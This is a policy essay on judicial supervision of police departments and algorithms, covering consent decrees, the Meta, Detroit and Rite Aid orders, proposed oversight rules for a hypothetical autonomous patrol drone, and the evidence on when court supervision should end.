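Judges have less power over people who never agreed to a decree. In *Firefighters v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the parties to a consent decree can't use it to impose duties on someone who hasn't consented. Police unions often haven't. A judge who has found a violation after a trial has more freedom to override a union contract, but cities and the Justice Department usually agree to decrees to avoid a trial.

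In 2014 a Seattle officer, Adley Shepherd, punched a handcuffed woman in the back of a patrol car and fractured a bone around her eye. The police chief fired him in 2016. He appealed under the union's contract, and in 2018 an arbitrator ordered the city to take him back. At about the same time, the city approved a new police contract that kept arbitration and weakened parts of its own accountability law.

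In May 2019 Judge Robart found that Seattle had fallen partly out of compliance because of how it held officers accountable. He told the city to propose a remedy, but he did not cancel the contract or restore the firing. The city had to ask the state courts to overturn the arbitrator's decision. It won, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2021, seven years after the punch.

Arbitration also protects officers from chiefs who want a scapegoat, which is a good reason to keep some form of it. The patrol drone has no job to protect, so a city could withdraw a faulty version of its software without arbitration. But the drone's pilots and the officers it summons would keep their rights under the union's contract, and the vendor would have its own contract.

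### The vendor's secrets and other people's data

If the drones' vendor isn't a party to the order, the court may have trouble controlling it directly. Under federal court rules, an order also binds a party's agents and anyone who knowingly helps the party disobey. That might cover a vendor that runs the fleet's software, but the vendor could contest this for months. The city should settle the question when it buys the drones, with a contract that requires the vendor to give the monitor access and obey the court's orders about the fleet. If the city has already signed a contract without these terms, the judge could still order the city to ground the drones until the vendor accepts them.

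The vendor could fairly object to publishing its source code, but courts routinely handle trade secrets with protective orders, which let named experts examine material without disclosing it. The monitor would seldom need the code. It would get more use from the detection thresholds, the update history and the vendor's test results, and from being able to run recorded encounters through any version of the software. The monitor could publish the error rates without revealing the code. If the vendor wanted to remove evidence from a report, the judge should read the full version and decide whether to allow it. Otherwise readers would have the same problem as readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic.

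Data from other organisations would be harder to control. If a group of shopkeepers ran its own facial recognition cameras and sent the drone a suspect's location, the log might show only an ordinary flight to that address. The court should require the police to log what prompted each flight, and forbid them to act on automated alerts from any group that refuses to let the monitor audit it. This would not affect ordinary emergency calls. The monitor should also pick some arrests each month and ask the officers how they knew where to go.

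The order has to set how long everyone keeps the evidence. If the vendor deleted video after 30 days, as Project NOLA did, and the monitor had to give 90 days' notice of an audit, all the video left at the start of the audit would date from after the notice. The vendor should keep the video of every encounter until the monitor has finished auditing that period, then delete it unless a complaint or court case requires it. Keeping video longer reduces the privacy of everyone in it, so only the monitor and people handling a particular case should be able to watch it.

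### Updates and grounding the fleet

A monthly update could change how the drone treats people without anyone at the city deciding that it should. The city might then tell the judge that it had acted in good faith and the vendor was to blame. To prevent this, the order should make the city responsible for whatever software it flies. Before installing an update, the city should have to test it on encounters that the monitor's reviewers have already judged, and reject it if it makes more serious mistakes than the current version. The city could install an urgent safety fix at once and test it afterward. The vendor should also keep the previous version ready so the city can restore it within minutes.

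Some faults will get through, and then someone has to be able to stop the drones. A police monitor normally has no such power. The court could divide it like this:

| Who | What they may stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Any drone the pilot is watching | Until a supervisor has reviewed the problem |
| Police duty commander | The whole fleet | Until the commander explains in writing why it is safe to resume |
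| Monitor | All automated patrols | Up to 72 hours |
| Judge | Any part of the programme, or all of it | As long as the judge orders |

The monitor needs this power because a judge may take days to act. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order quickly, but a party usually has to ask for it and supply evidence. The fleet would have about 820 encounters in 72 hours. If a bad update made the drones wrong about one person in ten, they would misjudge about 82 people in that time.

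This would create a small version of Oakland's conflict, because a monitor who had grounded the fleet would want to show that the grounding was necessary. The monitor should therefore have the power only to ground the fleet, not to redesign the software or discipline anyone. The judge should review the decision before the 72 hours run out, with advice from the separate team that checks the monitor's work. The monitor should need the judge's approval to renew the grounding.

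Grounding the fleet has drawbacks too, since a grounded drone can't find a lost child. During a grounding, pilots should still be able to fly drones to emergencies manually, with the faulty detection software turned off. A city can do without automated patrols for three days, though it couldn't take all its police officers off the streets while it retrained them. It should rehearse and time a grounding before launch, because the fleet would have about eleven encounters in every hour of delay.

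## Algorithms already under court or agency orders

The patrol drone is hypothetical, but courts already enforce orders that govern real algorithms. These orders cover Meta's system for delivering housing advertisements, the Detroit police's use of facial recognition, and facial recognition in the shops of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. None of them covers an autonomous enforcement system. Meta's software acts without a human decision, but it only determines who sees an advertisement, which isn't a coercive role. In Detroit and at Rite Aid, the software flagged a possible suspect and a person decided how to respond.

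### Meta's housing advertisements

A landlord who advertises on Facebook can choose a target audience, such as adults in one city. Meta's software then decides which of those people see the ad, partly by predicting who will click on it. In June 2022 the Justice Department alleged that this process discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. According to the department's page on the case, the company paid a $115,054 penalty, the most the Act allowed, and developed a "Variance Reduction System" to reduce the disparities.

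For each ad, the system compares the people who could have seen it with the people who did. Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, weighted by how many ads they normally see, but 60% of the ad's showings go to women. Meta would have to move a tenth of the showings from women to men to match the eligible audience, so the variance is 10%. In general:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

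Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It doesn't record their race, so it estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes and adds random noise to protect privacy.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how Meta corrects an imbalance in who sees an ad. Each time Meta can show someone an ad, it runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. An ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will respond, plus a score for quality. If an ad is reaching too few men, the system adjusts the ad's bids so that it is more likely to win auctions that would improve the balance. The software that makes these adjustments uses a numerical summary of each user and the latest measurement of the ad's variance, but it doesn't receive anyone's race or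 sex.

The judge adopted numerical targets in January 2023, after the two sides had negotiated them. The targets rose in three steps that year, and specify what share of housing ads must have a variance of at most 10% or 5%. These are the final targets and two sets of results for ads that Meta showed more than 1,000 times:

| Measure | Target | Sept–Dec 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
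| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

The first results come from the March 2024 edition of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*, and the second from the October 2024 edition. Meta also met four slightly lower targets for all housing ads shown at least 300 times.

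Meta reached its final targets about 18 months after settling. Chicago's police were in full compliance with about a third of their decree after seven years, but they had hundreds of requirements to meet and thousands of officers to retrain, while Meta had eight numerical targets and could change its software for every ad at once.

### How Guidehouse checked the figures

Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent. It recalculated every ad's variance from totals that Meta supplied, and its results matched Meta's exactly. The match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly. If the totals had been wrong, Guidehouse would have got the same wrong answer, because it had no access to individual users' records and ran no test ads of its own.

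It did find a clever way to examine steps it couldn't observe. It invented a million users and 1,000 ads, had Meta run them through Meta's process, and compared the results with its own calculations. Its questions led Meta to discover a fault in the real system. Meta estimates each eligible audience from a sample of up to 6,000 users, but in late 2023 about one sample in ten contained fewer than three-quarters of the users requested, and no alert had gone off.

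Guidehouse then assumed the worst, that every ad with a very small sample had missed its target. This would have lowered Meta's results by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. Meta had beaten every target by at least 1.2 points, so the fault didn't change the verdict, but Meta might not have found it without an outside reviewer. A monitor overseeing a patrol drone could test the vendor's record-keeping in the same way, by feeding it invented encounters whose correct totals the monitor already knew.

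Guidehouse also found that the test's results depend partly on a technical setting. Meta assigns a user to a racial group if the estimated probability is at least 50%. When Guidehouse tried 60% on the invented data, the share of larger ads with a variance of up to 10% rose from 77.4% to 79.0%. That 1.6-point increase is larger than the 1.3-point margin by which Meta beat the corresponding target in late 2023. Meta's 50% threshold gave the lower score, so there is no sign that the company was gaming the test. But a company free to change such a setting could turn a narrow failure into a pass.

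### Meeting the targets without reaching more people

The targets are based on how many times an ad is shown rather than how many people see it. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women have seen the ad.

The targets also give every ad equal weight, however many people see it. Meta may let 19% of its larger ads exceed 10% variance by race, and it can choose which ones. Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes figures, to estimate that exempting the largest 19% would leave out 79% of all showings. They have no evidence that Meta did this. Ads with more than 1,000 showings scored slightly better than the full set, which is mildly reassuring, but an ad with 1,000 showings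 is still tiny next to one with a million. Guidehouse had each ad's totals and could have checked whether the biggest ads were doing worse.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) identifies another gap, which is that the system measures race and sex separately and not in combination. Suppose the eligible audience has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. If Meta showed an ad only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, the variance would be zero for both race and sex even though no Black woman had seen the ad. The system also doesn't address disability or national origin, although the Fair Housing Act covers both.

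Meta can also reduce variance by showing an ad to fewer people in the group that sees it most, without showing it to more people in other groups. To find out what happens in practice, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled only one in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. They used ads for things like hair products, golf and university courses because Meta can reject housing ads that lack the label.

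The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But the researchers had to estimate the eligible audience's make-up from the average result of the ads with the system on, so those ads may look closer to the target than they were.

But switching the system on reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the ad less. When the researchers instead split an ad's budget equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women, the ad usually reached more people in every group than it did under Meta's system. So the loss of reach was probably avoidable, but Meta would have to split the budget because ordinary advertisers don't know users' race.

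Meta also volunteered to apply the system to job and credit ads, without court-ordered targets. The researchers tested this with the hair product ad on three audiences. When they labelled it as a housing ad, about 43% to 44% of its showings went to Black users, compared with 55% to 60% when they labelled it as employment or credit and 60% to 65% with no label. This was a small test of one ad, but it suggests that the binding targets accounted for most of the system's effect.

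The settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, has no entries after January 2023, so in nearly three years neither side had brought the judge a dispute or asked for more time. The settlement, as the U.S. Department of Justice published it, binds Meta only during its term. Unless the parties extended it in its last few months, Meta's duties lapsed on that date without Meta having to prove anything first. Meta still has to obey the Fair Housing Act, but the government would need a new case to enforce it.

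### Face matches in Detroit

Facial recognition software wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driving licence photo as a likely match for a man in a watch shop's 2018 security video (Fortune, 2024). Detroit police arrested him for theft. His was one of three known wrongful arrests of this kind in the city, all of Black people, according to the ACLU of Michigan, which helped represent him. In June 2024 the city settled his lawsuit without admitting liability, paying him $300,000 (ABC News, *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*) and accepting new rules.

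The agreement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) allows Detroit police to use facial recognition only on still images, and only when investigating a violent crime or a serious home invasion. They may not use it on live or recorded video or on mobile devices. Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on any match before it goes to an investigator as a lead.

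Officers can't arrest anyone or request an arrest warrant based on a face match alone, or even on a match plus a line-up identification. The software looks for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness may pick out the matched person because he looks like the culprit. The line-up then partly repeats the software's mistake instead of checking it. Officers need further reliable evidence that doesn't depend on the match, such as DNA or phone records, and two commanders must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing.

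The agreement also changes how officers run photo line-ups:

- A supervisor must first confirm that independent evidence links the suspect to the crime.
- The witness must have seen the culprit in person.
- An officer who doesn't know which photo shows the suspect presents at least six photos, one at a time.
- The line-up can't include a photo that came from the face search, and nobody may tell the witness that police used one.

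If prosecutors bring charges, police must give them a report on the search. The report must disclose poor lighting, a bad camera angle or any editing of the image, and how many other photos of the matched person are in the database. A match is less convincing if the software returned one old photo of someone but not five newer ones.

The department also had 180 days to audit its past cases. Its own Civil Rights Division had to review the log of face searches since February 2017 and find every case up to August 2023 in which a match led to an arrest or a warrant. For each case, the auditors had to record whether officers held a line-up and what independent evidence they had. If the auditors found no independent evidence, the department had to notify the prosecutor. The audit terms don't require the department to tell the person arrested, publish the results or send them to the judge.

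No monitor checks whether Detroit follows the rules. The judge kept the power to enforce the agreement until June 28, 2028, and Williams or the city can ask her to do so. Until then, the city can't weaken the new protections. The department must report its facial recognition searches every week to the Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian body, and an officer who breaks the facial recognition policy faces dismissal.

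The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls these practices the best in the nation for departments that insist on using the technology. The rules are good, but officers could get around them. The audit starts from the official log, so, like the one in New Orleans, it would miss a search that an officer asked someone else to run. The approval form lists fingerprint and DNA matches as supporting evidence, but it also lists "Other", under which a careless commander could accept something very weak. The department has to keep its records of who searched for what for only one year, although the judge's power lasts four, so evidence of a violation in 2024 could be gone before anyone asks her to act.

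The agreement sets no standard for the software's accuracy either. Police must report how many searches produced leads, but not how many of those leads pointed to the wrong person. One advantage is that the rule on independent evidence still works after a software update, but the match rate could get much worse and the required reports might not show it.

### Rite Aid's five-year ban

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took a stricter approach with Rite Aid. According to its December 2023 complaint, the company used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of earlier thefts or other trouble. The software alerted staff to matches, and they might follow the customer, search them, order them to leave or call the police. The FTC alleged that the software produced thousands of false matches, and that staff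 searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or tracked its false matches. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had only run a pilot, which it had ended more than three years before.

The company nevertheless agreed to a court order that bans it from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the photos it had collected, along with any algorithms developed from them, and tell its vendors to do the same. An order that covered only the photos would let a company keep the software it had built with them.

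Rite Aid could have returned to facial recognition after five years, but only if it first assessed the risks and tested the system's accuracy, then repeated both regularly. The order required the tests to cover whether errors fell more heavily on people of a particular race, sex or age, or on disabled people. It also required the company to tell customers when it added them to a watch list and when it acted against them because of a match, and to answer their complaints in writing. If the company couldn't control the risks, it would have had to stop using the system.

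During the ban, there was little to check beyond whether the system was off. After it, Rite Aid would have done most of the checking itself. The order required an outside assessor for the company's data security, but the company would have run its own accuracy tests, and its chief executive would have certified compliance to the FTC each year. A company that tests its own system could use sharp, well-lit photos in the tests and blurry ones in its shops.

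A breach could have led to contempt proceedings. But Rite Aid had already been under an FTC data security order since 2010, which the FTC alleged it had violated. An order that relies on a company to report its own failures can go unenforced for years.

Nobody will find out whether the conditions would have worked, because Rite Aid went bankrupt and closed its last shops in 2025.

### Adapting the orders to the patrol drone

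The Meta case is the best evidence that a court can enforce a numerical target on an algorithm. Guidehouse could recalculate the result for every qualifying ad rather than a sample, and Meta met the targets quickly. But the target has to measure what matters to people, and copying Meta's measure could make a coercive system worse. Suppose the patrol drone follows 30 in every 1,000 residents of one neighbourhood and 10 in every 1,000 of another. The city could remove the difference by following 30 in both. To prevent this, a court that wanted equal treatment would also need to cap the total number of people followed.

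The court should count people as well as encounters, because 1,000 encounters could mean that the drone followed 1,000 people once or 100 people ten times each. Counting people is difficult because the city has to recognise someone to know that the drone has followed them before, and running facial recognition on everyone would be hard to justify for a better statistic. Reviewers could instead compare the videos from a few neighbourhoods and estimate how often the same people appear.

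Detroit's rule on independent evidence would suit the officers who respond to the drone's alerts. They should need grounds of their own, such as what they saw or what a witness told them, before they search or arrest anyone. The rule works less well for the drone itself, because the drone can start following someone without an officer's approval. Requiring a second program to confirm the decision first would help only if someone other than the vendor built that program.

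The order against Rite Aid would be a good model for a drone that has already done serious harm. The city would keep the faulty function switched off until it had proved that it could run the function safely, so the people the drone had followed would not have to prove that it was unsafe. Someone other than the city or the vendor should run the safety tests.

All three orders leave major questions about the patrol drone unanswered. Meta's software acts alone, but someone who misses an ad for a flat can still find the flat another way, whereas being followed home by a drone can't be undone. Meta was meeting its targets, and Rite Aid had switched its system off years before the order, so neither case tested how fast a court can stop an algorithm that is harming people.

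## When supervision should end

Supervision ends too early if the police would go back to breaking the law without it, and too late if the department would behave just as well on its own. Ending too early is usually the worse mistake, because residents suffer the unlawful stops and injuries, and it takes years to bring supervision back. But while supervision continues, the city shares control of its police with a federal judge whom voters can't replace, and it may be spending over a million dollars a year on a monitor who has a financial interest in staying.

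Nobody can observe how a supervised department would behave unsupervised. A good record may mean that the reforms have taken hold, or only that officers know someone is checking. A sustainment period can help distinguish the two, but only if the monitor does less during it.

### The legal test

Most decrees set their own conditions for ending. Cleveland's requires two years of sustained compliance, or one year for its rules on searches. A city that hasn't met the conditions can still ask for release under Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule lets a judge lift a judgment if the party has satisfied it, if a court has reversed an earlier judgment it was based on, or if continuing to enforce it would be unfair. Cities that haven't finished their reforms usually rely on the last of these grounds.

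In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a party seeking release from a consent decree must show a significant change in the facts or the law. Judge Solomon Oliver of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio explained the test in his *Order* (2026) on Cleveland's police. A change in the facts counts if it makes the decree much harder to obey, makes it unworkable because of unforeseen obstacles, or makes enforcement harmful to the public. Inconvenience isn't enough. If the city expected the change when it signed the decree, it must also convince the judge that it signed in good faith and made a reasonable effort to comply.

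*Horne v. Flores* (2009) is more favourable to cities. A federal judge had found that Arizona was underfunding the teaching of pupils learning English in Nogales and had ordered the state to fix this. State officials argued that better teaching methods and management had since solved the problem. By five votes to four, the justices held that the lower courts had focused too much on funding and should have asked whether Arizona was now obeying federal law, whether through funding or other means. The U.S. Supreme Court (2009) told judges to take a "flexible approach" and to return responsibility promptly to state officials when circumstances warrant. Once a state has achieved an order's objective and put a "durable remedy" in place, the judge should end the order.

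A federal appeals court later explained that a remedy is durable if the defendant now complies with the federal law the decree was meant to enforce, and would continue to comply without a judge's supervision. A court can decide the first condition as a question of fact, but it has to predict the second. Kelley, in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes confusion among the lower courts about what a durable remedy is, when a city needs one, and whether *Horne* covers consent decrees.

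The disagreement matters because a decree usually demands more than the Constitution does. A judge who follows *Rufo* closely will ask why the city shouldn't keep its promises, while one who follows *Horne* will mainly ask whether the city is still breaking the law.

### Cleveland's first release and second request

In 2004 the Justice Department recommended reforms in Cleveland, and the city agreed to rewrite its rules on force and on reviewing police shootings. A year later the department found that the city had complied, and the agreement ended. In November 2012 more than 100 officers joined a car chase that broke police rules, and 13 of them fired 137 shots at the car, killing two unarmed people. When federal investigators returned in 2013, they found many of the same faults, and some of the problems with complaints had got worse.

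Supervision ended too early in 2005, although a longer agreement might also have failed. The first agreement was voluntary and, according to the Justice Department, had not created the systems of accountability needed for a lasting remedy.

In February 2026 Cleveland and the Justice Department asked Judge Oliver to end the decree that followed. Their *Joint Motion to Terminate Settlement Agreement* argued that the city had achieved substantial compliance and a durable remedy. They relied mainly on the sections covering force, mental health crises and searches, and argued that the Constitution doesn't require the other reforms, such as better supervision and community engagement, so enforcing those was no longer fair.

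Oliver refused in May to end the court's supervision. The Justice Department's investigation had traced the excessive force partly to poor supervision, training and investigations, so he would not treat the decree's sections on those subjects as optional. The monitor had formally assessed 174 of the decree's paragraphs and given 53 of them the top grade. The parties had also not explained why the city should skip its sustainment period.

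Cleveland's best evidence was on force. Reviewers found it necessary, proportionate and reasonable in 97% of the cases they examined from the two lower levels of force. But the police board that reviews force became less rigorous when its leadership changed. None of the 15 paragraphs on searches had earned the top grade, and supervisors' reviews of searches varied widely in quality. Cleveland would probably have lost under *Horne* as well, because it hadn't shown that good conduct would survive a change of personnel.

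Oliver also counted some much smaller failings against the city. For example, the police had not consistently asked the civilian police commission about equipment, and had not updated a staff-support policy last revised in 2010. Those may be worth fixing, but a city with only failings like these left should no longer be under a federal judge.

The case also shows the risk when both parties want to end the decree. The law professor Jonathan Witmer-Rich told Signal Cleveland (2026) that the city, the Justice Department and the judge each play an independent role, but once the city and the department agreed, nobody was left to argue for keeping the decree. Judge Oliver declined a brief from the police commission, partly because he didn't want to referee a dispute between the city and one of its own agencies. He read the record himself and found the gaps, but a busier judge might not have. A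 court in this position should appoint a lawyer to argue for continued supervision.

The Justice Department appealed in July 2026, filing a one-page notice without giving its reasons, according to News 5 Cleveland. The appeal could settle which test judges in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee must use.

### Whether reforms outlast supervision

There is little evidence on what happens after supervision ends. Chanin (2015), in *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform*, started with the 24 police agencies that the Justice Department had required to reform between 1994 and 2008. Eleven had completed their agreements, but only Pittsburgh, Cincinnati and Washington, DC, were willing or able to supply data on outcomes. He tracked complaints, use of force, lawsuits and officer injuries for as many years as each city's records allowed, and interviewed police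 chiefs, monitors and local leaders.

| City | Supervised | Allegations of misconduct after supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 1997–2002 | Averaged 822 a year over the next six years, up from 556 under the decree |
| Washington, DC | 2001–2008 | Rose from 771 in 2007 to 1,259 in 2009 |
| Cincinnati | 2002–2007 | Excessive-force allegations fell 36% from 2006 to 2012, to 56 |

Cincinnati's improvement is the most convincing. Complaints fell even though the city had made them easier to file, by allowing residents to complain anonymously, by phone or by email. Officers also used force 46% less in 2012 than in 2002, although part of that fall came during supervision. Cincinnati had signed a separate agreement with community groups and the police union, which may have helped by giving more people a stake in the reforms. With only three cities to compare, this explanation is just a plausible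 guess.

Washington's record is mixed. Allegations were already rising by about 15% a year under supervision. Recorded force fell sharply in 2008 and 2009, and successful lawsuits over force continued to decline. But police arrested more than 90 of the city's officers between 2009 and 2012, which would be unlikely in a well-run department.

Chanin draws no causal conclusions, because many of the records start too late or change their definitions. The sample may also be too favourable, since departments with bad results have a reason not to share them. Cleveland, whose reforms had failed, was one of the eight agencies that did not supply data.

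### Pittsburgh after the decree

The Vera Institute of Justice, a research organisation, studied Pittsburgh's police before and after their release from the decree. Between March 2003 and March 2004, it surveyed officers and interviewed local leaders. According to Chanin, it found the police still using the new training, the regular inspections and the software that flags officers with repeated problems. Most officers resented the decree and very few thought it had improved their work, but Vera concluded that the main changes had survived.

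That conclusion was fair after about a year, but it didn't hold. Robert McNeilly, the chief who had carried out the reforms, left in January 2006 after a new mayor took office. He had offered to help his successor, but the mayor's spokesperson turned him down. Officers used force an average of 1,033 times a year from 2003 to 2005 and 1,427 times a year from 2006 to 2012, an increase of 38%. Discipline of officers declined over the decade. Crime also declined, so rising crime can't explain the increase in force.

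Other failures followed. Protesters sued over mass arrests at the 2009 G20 summit. In early 2010, officers allegedly beat Jordan Miles, an unarmed high school student, and the department kept them on after federal prosecutors declined to charge them. A later chief, Nathan Harper, went to prison for corruption. In 2014, the mayor said the police were close to needing another decree.

Some of the decline may have had little to do with ending supervision. Complaints had been growing since 1998, and there are no comparable figures for use of force under the decree. Still, the timing suggests that the reforms depended heavily on one chief, McNeilly. He left more than three years after the decree ended, so even an extra two-year sustainment period would have ended too early to catch what followed. A court can't reasonably keep supervising a department until every reform-minded chief has retired.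 A light outside check that continues after the court leaves is a better remedy, and Chanin also recommends one.

### Seattle, New Orleans and Oakland

In early May 2020 Seattle and the Justice Department asked Judge Robart to end most of the city's decree. The city withdrew the request in June, after its officers had used tear gas and blast balls on protesters. In 2023 Robart narrowed the decree to crowd control and officer accountability, and he ended the case in September 2025. Narrowing the decree first was sensible because it let the court concentrate on what had gone wrong.

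New Orleans left court supervision more quickly. Its two-year sustainment period began in January 2025, but on October 11 the city and the Justice Department jointly asked Judge Morgan to dissolve the decree. She agreed on November 19, about ten months into the period. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's one-page *Order* (2025) gives no reasons.

There were good arguments for release. The Office of the Consent Decree Monitor reported that the police had corrected the constitutional failures in their use of force, and that officers routinely reported force as required. But the same report recommended a modern early-warning system within six months and better training for the board that reviews force, whose work had varied depending on who sat on it. The police also never presented their audits to the city council during the sustainment period, although the plan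 called for it. That November, officers were still sending photographs to the private camera network whose live alerts the police chief had paused.

The full two years would have covered a new mayor's first year, and Pittsburgh's reforms didn't survive that kind of change. Nobody can yet say that New Orleans was released too early, but the city lost its best chance to find out while a judge could still act. At the very least, Morgan should have explained in writing why ten months were enough.

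In Oakland, people more often complained that supervision had lasted too long. In May 2026 the monitor reported that the police had complied with all 51 reforms for the first time in 23 years. By September they had again missed the target of finishing 85% of serious misconduct investigations within 180 days. According to ABC News, some civil rights groups asked Judge William Orrick to wait at least another year before ending supervision. The plaintiffs' lawyers did not oppose ending it. Orrick said the court should "get out of the way" and ended supervision.

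The police chief, James Beere, said many of the late cases were complex shootings by officers. A thorough investigation can take more than 180 days, so missing the target doesn't prove bad policing. But long delays also matter most to residents in these cases. Beere had taken over only in July, as the department's sixteenth head under supervision, so the court had little evidence of how the police would perform under him.

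Orrick's decision was still defensible. After 23 years, it was reasonable to doubt that one more would make the department reliable, and Oakland has a civilian police commission that voters created in 2016. He could instead have released the city from everything except the rule on timely investigations and asked for a single report in a year. That would have required little work and kept some pressure on the department.

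### Baltimore and partial release

Judges can end a decree one section at a time. In 2021 a court released the Virgin Islands police from the training section of their decree after three years of substantial compliance. In January 2026 the judge and monitors in Baltimore found that the police had fully complied with the sections on technology and on recruitment and retention, according to the Baltimore Police Department's *Baltimore Police Found in Full and Effective Compliance* (2026).

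Nine months later, as Mann reported, Judge Bredar said he couldn't release the department until it dealt with its persistent shortage of officers. The two findings are compatible, because a city can do everything a decree requires to recruit and keep officers and still not have enough. The shortage matters to the court if it stops supervisors from reviewing uses of force or investigators from finishing misconduct cases. But if Baltimore is doing all it reasonably can and still can't hire enough, keeping it under supervision won't produce more officers. Bredar should then ask whether the department can do the essential work with the officers it has.

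Bredar also wants the department to overhaul how it disciplines officers, which is a stronger reason to wait. A department without a working disciplinary system can do little to correct itself after the monitor leaves. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland holds quarterly public hearings on the decree, so residents can at least see what is delaying release.

### Minneapolis and Louisville

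Minneapolis and Louisville agreed to consent decrees with the Justice Department after police killed George Floyd and Breonna Taylor, but no judge had approved them when the Trump administration took office. In May 2025 the Justice Department abandoned both. It argued that the earlier investigations had used flawed methods and incomplete data, and had wrongly treated racial disparities as proof of intentional discrimination. It also objected that the decrees would be expensive and take control of the police away from local people for years.

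The objection about disparities is serious. Officers may stop one group more often for reasons other than bias, and a court should want better evidence than a raw difference. But both investigations also reported unlawful force and searches in individual cases, which don't depend on those statistics. No court tested either account, because no judgment was in force and so nobody had to satisfy Rule 60(b)(5).

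Both cities said they would continue reform. Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey promised to carry out the federal agreement anyway, and the city remains bound by its separate decree with the state. Louisville Mayor Craig Greenberg announced a local plan with its own independent monitor. A local monitor can do useful work, but a later mayor could drop the plan, and residents would have no decree to enforce. Minneapolis residents are better protected because a state judge can still enforce the state decree.

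### Software updates and the sustainment period

The patrol drone's monthly updates create a problem that police departments don't have. If every update restarted a two-year sustainment period, supervision would never end, and the vendor would have a reason to hold back safety fixes. But if updates never restarted the period, the vendor could run a cautious version until supervision ended and replace it the next month.

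The court should therefore set two review periods. The first would cover the city's ability to supervise the fleet by testing updates, investigating complaints and correcting mistakes. It would last two years, and updates would not restart it, because the people and procedures stay the same. The second would cover what the drones do to people. It would last a year, to include every season, and a major update would restart it for the functions that changed.

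The vendor shouldn't decide which updates count as major. Before each update, the city could run the old and new versions on the previous month's 8,300 recorded encounters and count how often their decisions differ. If they differed in at most 1% of encounters, or 83, people could judge every difference in about 28 hours. An update that changed more decisions than that would count as major. So would one that let the drone look for a new offence, give a new kind of order or recognise faces, however few decisions changed in the test.

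Twenty-four updates that each changed just under 1% of decisions could together change nearly a quarter of them. So the city should also compare each new version with the one in use when the clock last started, and restart the clock if the total change exceeds the limit.

This test has gaps. The city would need to add some footage of people the old version ignored, and a recording can't show how someone would have reacted to a different order. Reviewers should therefore check a random sample of real encounters in the first weeks after each update.

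Before supervision of the city's own work ends, the city should have to pass a harder test than two years without problems. The monitor could have the vendor put a known fault into a copy of the software that is never used in flight, and see whether the city's testers find it. Testers who catch only half of such faults would have about a 3% chance of catching five in a row. Some of these tests should come after a new police chief or head of testing takes over, because such changes weakened the reviews in Cleveland and probably the reforms in Pittsburgh.

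### Reopening supervision

If problems return after a judge has closed a police case, the government usually has to start again. Cleveland's second investigation began in March 2013, and the judge approved the new decree 27 months later, in June 2015. The patrol drone would have about 225,000 encounters in that time. If 1% were wrongful, about 2,250 people would be wrongly followed, ordered about or reported to officers.

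The order should instead let the judge bring the monitor back for five years after supervision ends. There is a partial precedent in Los Angeles, where a transition agreement in 2009 let the federal court keep its authority until the police had dealt with the remaining problems. A city could fairly object that *Horne* entitles it to a clean exit, so the parties should agree on this term at the start. These events should reopen supervision:

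| Event | What happens next |
|---|---|
| An independent investigator blames the drone or its operators for a death or serious injury | The city grounds the function involved and the monitor returns |
| Wrongful encounters pass the court's limit | The monitor investigates for 90 days |
| The drone gains a new coercive function | The monitor supervises that function for a year |
| The city or vendor withholds or deletes records | The judge holds a hearing within a week |
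| The city cuts the local oversight body's budget or removes its members without cause | The judge decides whether the monitor should return |

Withheld records belong on the list because cities do withhold them. In December 2023 Cleveland cut off the monitor's and the Justice Department's access to police databases they had used for years, saying state law might forbid that access. Judge Oliver restored it in March 2024, which he could not have done if the decree had already ended.

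The limit on wrongful encounters has to allow for chance. Suppose people judge a random 300 encounters a month and the true error rate is 1%, so they would expect to find three wrongful ones. If finding eight or more brought the monitor back, there would be about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the error rate tripled to 3%, there would be about a two-thirds chance of bringing the monitor back in the first month, and nearly a 90% chance within two. A false alarm would put the city through a 90-day investigation, which seems reasonable in exchange for finding a bad update that quickly.

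### The permanent local body

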